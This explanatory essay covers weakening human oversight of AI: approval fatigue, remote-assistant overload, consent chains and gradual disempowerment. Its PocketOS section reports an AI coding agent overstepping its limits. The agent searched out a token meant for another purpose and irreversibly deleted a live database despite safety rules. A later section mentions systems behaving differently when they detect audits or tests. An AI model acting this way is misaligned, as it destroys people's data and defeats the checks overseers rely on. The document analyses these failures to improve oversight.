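Users of Claude Code can stop repeated approval prompts by writing a standing rule that allows a whole type of command. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Five per cent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

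Each rule probably seemed sensible to the person who wrote it. A developer who has approved 30 harmless Python commands wants the prompts to stop. But the rule that stops them also permits every later Python command, harmful or not, even after the task ends. Approval fatigue therefore leads people to remove checks as well as to miss bad actions.

The warning sign is a fall in approval requests while the amount of work stays the same. If the refund desk's clerks used to see 50 requests a day and now see 20, the shop should find out which standing rules account for the other 30. Each rule needs an owner and an expiry date, and the gate should ignore any rule that is too broad. Similarly, Claude Code now suspends rules that would allow arbitrary commands while it is in auto mode, though they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

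These figures are good evidence that permissions widen, because they record what people did with their settings. They are weaker evidence of danger, because Anthropic published them to argue for its own replacement for manual approval, and they do not measure how many of these users were harmed. Some may have been working on isolated test machines, where an unlimited rule can do little damage.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

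PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how an AI agent deleted the company's live database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test copy of the system, it ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token (a digital key) and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete data. The project had written safety rules, but the agent still deleted the database in nine seconds with a single command.

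The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

Railway eventually recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware and the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed. Each had reason to blame the other, but they agree that the token in this case could do far more than anyone at PocketOS intended.

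| Question | What the answer was before the deletion |
|---|---|
| Authority | PocketOS meant the token for web addresses. Nobody had decided that an agent could use it to delete data. |
| Risk | A deletion from Railway's dashboard was reversible for 48 hours. The same deletion by direct command took effect immediately, and it made the backups disappear from view too. |
| Intervention | Nothing asked for approval or delayed the command, so nobody could step in. |
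| Consequences | Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of discovering the loss, but more than 30 hours later nobody could tell him whether the data was recoverable. |

In the PocketOS case, the questions of authority and intervention had not been answered. The question of risk had been, but the answer relied on backups that a single command could remove. The question of consequences was answered best, mainly because a missing database is hard to overlook. A wrong refusal at the refund desk would be much easier to miss.

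Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a week later that deletions by direct command would also be reversible for 48 hours. This would have saved PocketOS even if the agent had behaved the same way. The gap was already known. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, that the 48-hour window covered only deletions from the dashboard and that the documentation said so. Howarth lists a related failure, in which organisations treat each breakdown as a separate case and never revise the limits.

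Similar incidents came before and after. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then separated its test databases from live ones and improved its ability to restore data. More recently, an agent reportedly erased a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*. These cases show that the failure recurs, but not how often, because nobody publishes how many agents with this kind of access cause no trouble.

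### Operators who lose the skill

Suppose the refund software settles all ordinary claims and passes only the unusual ones to clerks. The clerks then have to judge the hardest claims with less and less experience of ordinary ones. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), arguing that automation gives operators less practice while leaving them the most difficult exceptions (as summarised in Li, Liu and colleagues, *The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026).

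Skill in the work itself seems to matter for supervision. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with hidden defects in an agent's code, beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages mean little, but the results suggest that familiarity with the software may not replace knowledge of the job. In separate interviews by the same researchers, one person said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

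The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 doctors whose clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction, 1,443 in total. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. One of the researchers, Marcin Romańczyk, suggested to Fortune (2025) that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

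The study did not assign AI use at random, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

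| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same, which looks like chance. But some of the less experienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the experienced group's result is still compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

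Both findings could be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI in their other procedures, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is removed. That would not help the refund clerks, who have to spot the software's errors while working with it every day. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

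Loss of skill is therefore plausible but not well established, and nobody has measured it in work much like refunds. A shop can watch for it by testing whether clerks still decide claims correctly without seeing the software's answer. The 50 daily audits already require clerks to decide claims this way. At three minutes each, the audits take 150 minutes a day, so a shop that kept only two clerks would give each 75 minutes of unaided practice. The colonoscopy studies do not show how much practice is enough.

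### One supervisor for many systems

A person who watches 40 systems cannot follow what each is doing, as they could with one, so they have to wait for a system to request help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 driverless taxis, or about 43 cars each. A car sends the assistants a request for advice when its software is uncertain.

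People can keep up with self-driving cars' requests for confirmation as long as the cars ask at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. The county's transportation authority reports that at least three of the cars obstructed emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure".

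A simple calculation shows how suddenly this can happen:

share of time busy = systems per person × questions per system per hour × minutes per question ÷ 60

Suppose each car asks one question every two hours, and an answer takes a minute. An assistant with 43 cars is then busy 36% of the time. If a power cut makes every car ask four times as often, the figure rises to 143%. Each assistant receives 86 questions an hour and can answer 60, so after two hours 52 questions are waiting, and a new one has to wait almost an hour. A manager who set staffing by the average day would not see the problem until a surge like this happened.

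The sign to watch is therefore how long questions wait for an answer at the busiest times. Staffing has to allow for events that affect every system at once, and each system needs something safe to do if nobody answers. A system handling a refund can wait, but a driverless taxi that waits in the road may block an ambulance.

Waymo responded partly by reducing how often its cars request confirmation from people. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the company had introduced the confirmations as an early precaution and is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This may well be the right change, given how many dark traffic signals the cars crossed. But Waymo gave the cars more autonomy because human attention was short, and that change needs its own evidence of safety.

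The San Francisco case is well documented, and Waymo accepts the main facts, but outsiders still can't tell how little supervision the vehicles normally get. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about their remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Consent that weakens along a chain

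Agents that pass work to other agents can also lose track of what a person agreed to. Suppose a customer lets the shop's agent search her email for a receipt to support her claim. The agent gives a helper access to the mailbox, and the helper passes that access to a fraud-checking agent, which reads her other messages for signs of dishonesty. Each step is related to her claim, but she agreed only to a search for a receipt.

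Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, analyses this problem for robots. He identifies four things that make it worse: the action may be irreversible, time passes between the consent and the action, later robots don't know the conditions the person attached, and everyday language is vague. In his example, a patient agrees that a robot nurse may help with "daily care". The nurse asks a pharmacy robot to deliver medicine, and the pharmacy robot asks a bedside robot to administer it. Haklidir proposes a score, with each item rated from 0 to 1:

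risk = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × delay + 0.2 × length of chain + 0.2 × vagueness

For the medicine, the ratings are 0.6, 0.375, 0.6 and 0.3, so the score is 0.495. This exceeds Haklidir's threshold of 0.45, so the system has to ask the patient again. The delay rating is 0.375 because three hours have passed out of a maximum of eight. If only one hour had passed, the score would be 0.445 and the robot could go ahead on the score alone, although the patient would have agreed to nothing more specific. Haklidir says the weights and threshold need testing, and he has no data yet.

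His fixed rules seem more useful. A robot may not pass on a person's consent unless that person allowed it, and it must ask the person directly before any irreversible action, whatever the score. The shop could also send the customer's own words with each task, so that every agent's request for access can be compared with them. An action that nobody can trace back to something the customer said would be a good warning sign.

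### Competitors who skip the review

A rival can save time and money by skipping careful review. If a rival of the refund desk stops reviewing claims, it saves $2,000 a day and makes 20 more errors. Suppose half of these are wrong payments and half are wrong refusals. The wrong payments cost the rival $800, but the wrong refusals save it $800 that it owed to customers. It therefore keeps the whole $2,000, at least until those customers complain or leave. It also answers within seconds, which honest customers will like.

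The direct evidence for this pressure is weak. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that without AI tools "we will be behind, because others are using AI tools". Anthropic reports that in companies that adopted auto mode, the people who used it completed about 25% more code changes, but Anthropic sells the product, and those people may have been more productive anyway. The sign to look for is a manager who reduces review and gives a competitor's speed as the only reason.

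A single shop can respond by choosing controls that take little time, such as a payment gate, and reserving slow human review for the few claims that need it. That does not help where careful review is inherently slow. Only a rule that binds every competitor, or one that makes them pay for wrong refusals, would remove the advantage of skipping that review.

### Behaviour that changes when nobody is watching

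Some AI systems behave differently when they can detect a test, and Howarth relays a warning from NIST that models can cheat on evaluations of agents. Some systems also act outside the limits people set for them.

Both weaken the evidence an organisation gathers while it supervises a system. A trial justifies more autonomy only if the system will behave afterwards as it did in the trial. If software makes errors in 3% of payments when it can detect an audit and 8% when it can't, checking 15,000 payments instead of 1,500 will only give a more precise estimate of the 3% rate. Masking also makes supervised results look too good. A blind sample can correct for masking, but it may not correct for software that behaves differently when it detects an audit.

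The shop should therefore choose which claims to audit after the software has acted on them, and leave nothing in a claim that marks it as a test. It should also enforce its most important limits through the payment gate rather than the software. The known cases show that systems can act this way, but not how common this is among ordinary business systems.

### Whether approved steps can add up to lost control

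*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society through many small handovers to AI, even if no one skips a check and there is no hostile machine or sudden disaster. Businesses and governments have had to take notice of people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. As these institutions come to rely on AI instead, they have less need to respond to people, and people have fewer ways to pressure them.

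The same thing could happen on a small scale at the refund desk. The manager raises the payment limit after a good trial. With fewer claims to review, she lets three of the five clerks go. The software starts summarising complaints for her, which saves an hour a day. Later it proposes changes to the returns policy based on those summaries, and she approves them because they are sensible. A clerk who thought the 30-day deadline unfair to someone in hospital could once have argued with her or quietly made an exception, but that clerk has left. The manager has approved every step and can still change any rule, but she now knows what happens at the desk only through the software's summaries and could not run it without the software.

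Testing each handover separately can miss a gradual loss of control because each test compares the new arrangement only with the previous one. Suppose each handover makes people 5% less likely to notice and correct a bad policy. Few organisations could detect a change that small, but after 20 handovers the likelihood would fall to about 36% of its original value (0.95²⁰).

Li and colleagues reply that people can delegate execution, routine decisions and even most checking, as long as they or their institutions keep the authority to set and revise the purposes and standards that the system serves. On this view, the shop can let software pay refunds without losing control, but it would lose control if the software came to decide what counts as a fair refund.

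Li and colleagues begin their argument with a limit on monitoring. Suppose a system serves its goal in one case and departs from it in another, but both cases leave exactly the same record inside the system. A monitor that reads only the record must classify both cases the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. Their example is a reference in a scientific paper, which looks the same on the page whether or not the cited work exists, so only a search of the literature can show whether it does. They call a point where such outside information, or a human standard, enters the system an *anchor*. In their view, software can supply much of the information but not the authority to choose the goal.

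The reply identifies what people need to keep, but it does not show that they will keep it. Li and colleagues limit their claim to systems that serve human purposes, which makes it nearly true by definition that the purposes must come from people. The sceptic worries that a system could stop serving those purposes while everyone still believed that it did. Li and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether an authorised change of goal still takes effect once a system is running.

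People also have to review the work well at the anchors. Li and colleagues consider a task of 100 steps, each with at least a 95% chance of being right if the earlier ones were. They place a check after every 13 steps, because the chance that 13 steps in a row are right is still just above half. If each check corrects 99% of the faulty work that reaches it, the chance that all eight checks leave the work correct is at least 96%. But reviewers at the refund desk catch only half of the errors, and at that rate the minimum drops to 11%. Li and colleagues also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

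An organisation can test whether its authority over purposes is real. The refund manager could extend the returns deadline from 30 days to 45 and have someone outside the team check whether the software, and every agent it passes work to, starts paying claims made on day 40. She could talk to refused customers herself before deciding on a policy, so that her reasons don't all come from the software's summaries. Once a year, the clerks could run the desk for a day without the software. She should compare their results with last year's and with those from before the first handover, because a slow decline shows up only over the longer period.

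If the desk passes, the manager has good evidence that she can still change what the software does and knows enough to tell when she should. If it fails, her signature on each handover is weak evidence of control. These tests work because one manager can set the shop's purposes. Nobody can do that for an economy, so every shop could pass while competition pushed them all towards rules that few customers or staff would have chosen. Li and colleagues leave it to society to judge whether the people who set a standard have the right to do so, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that society could still act on its judgement.
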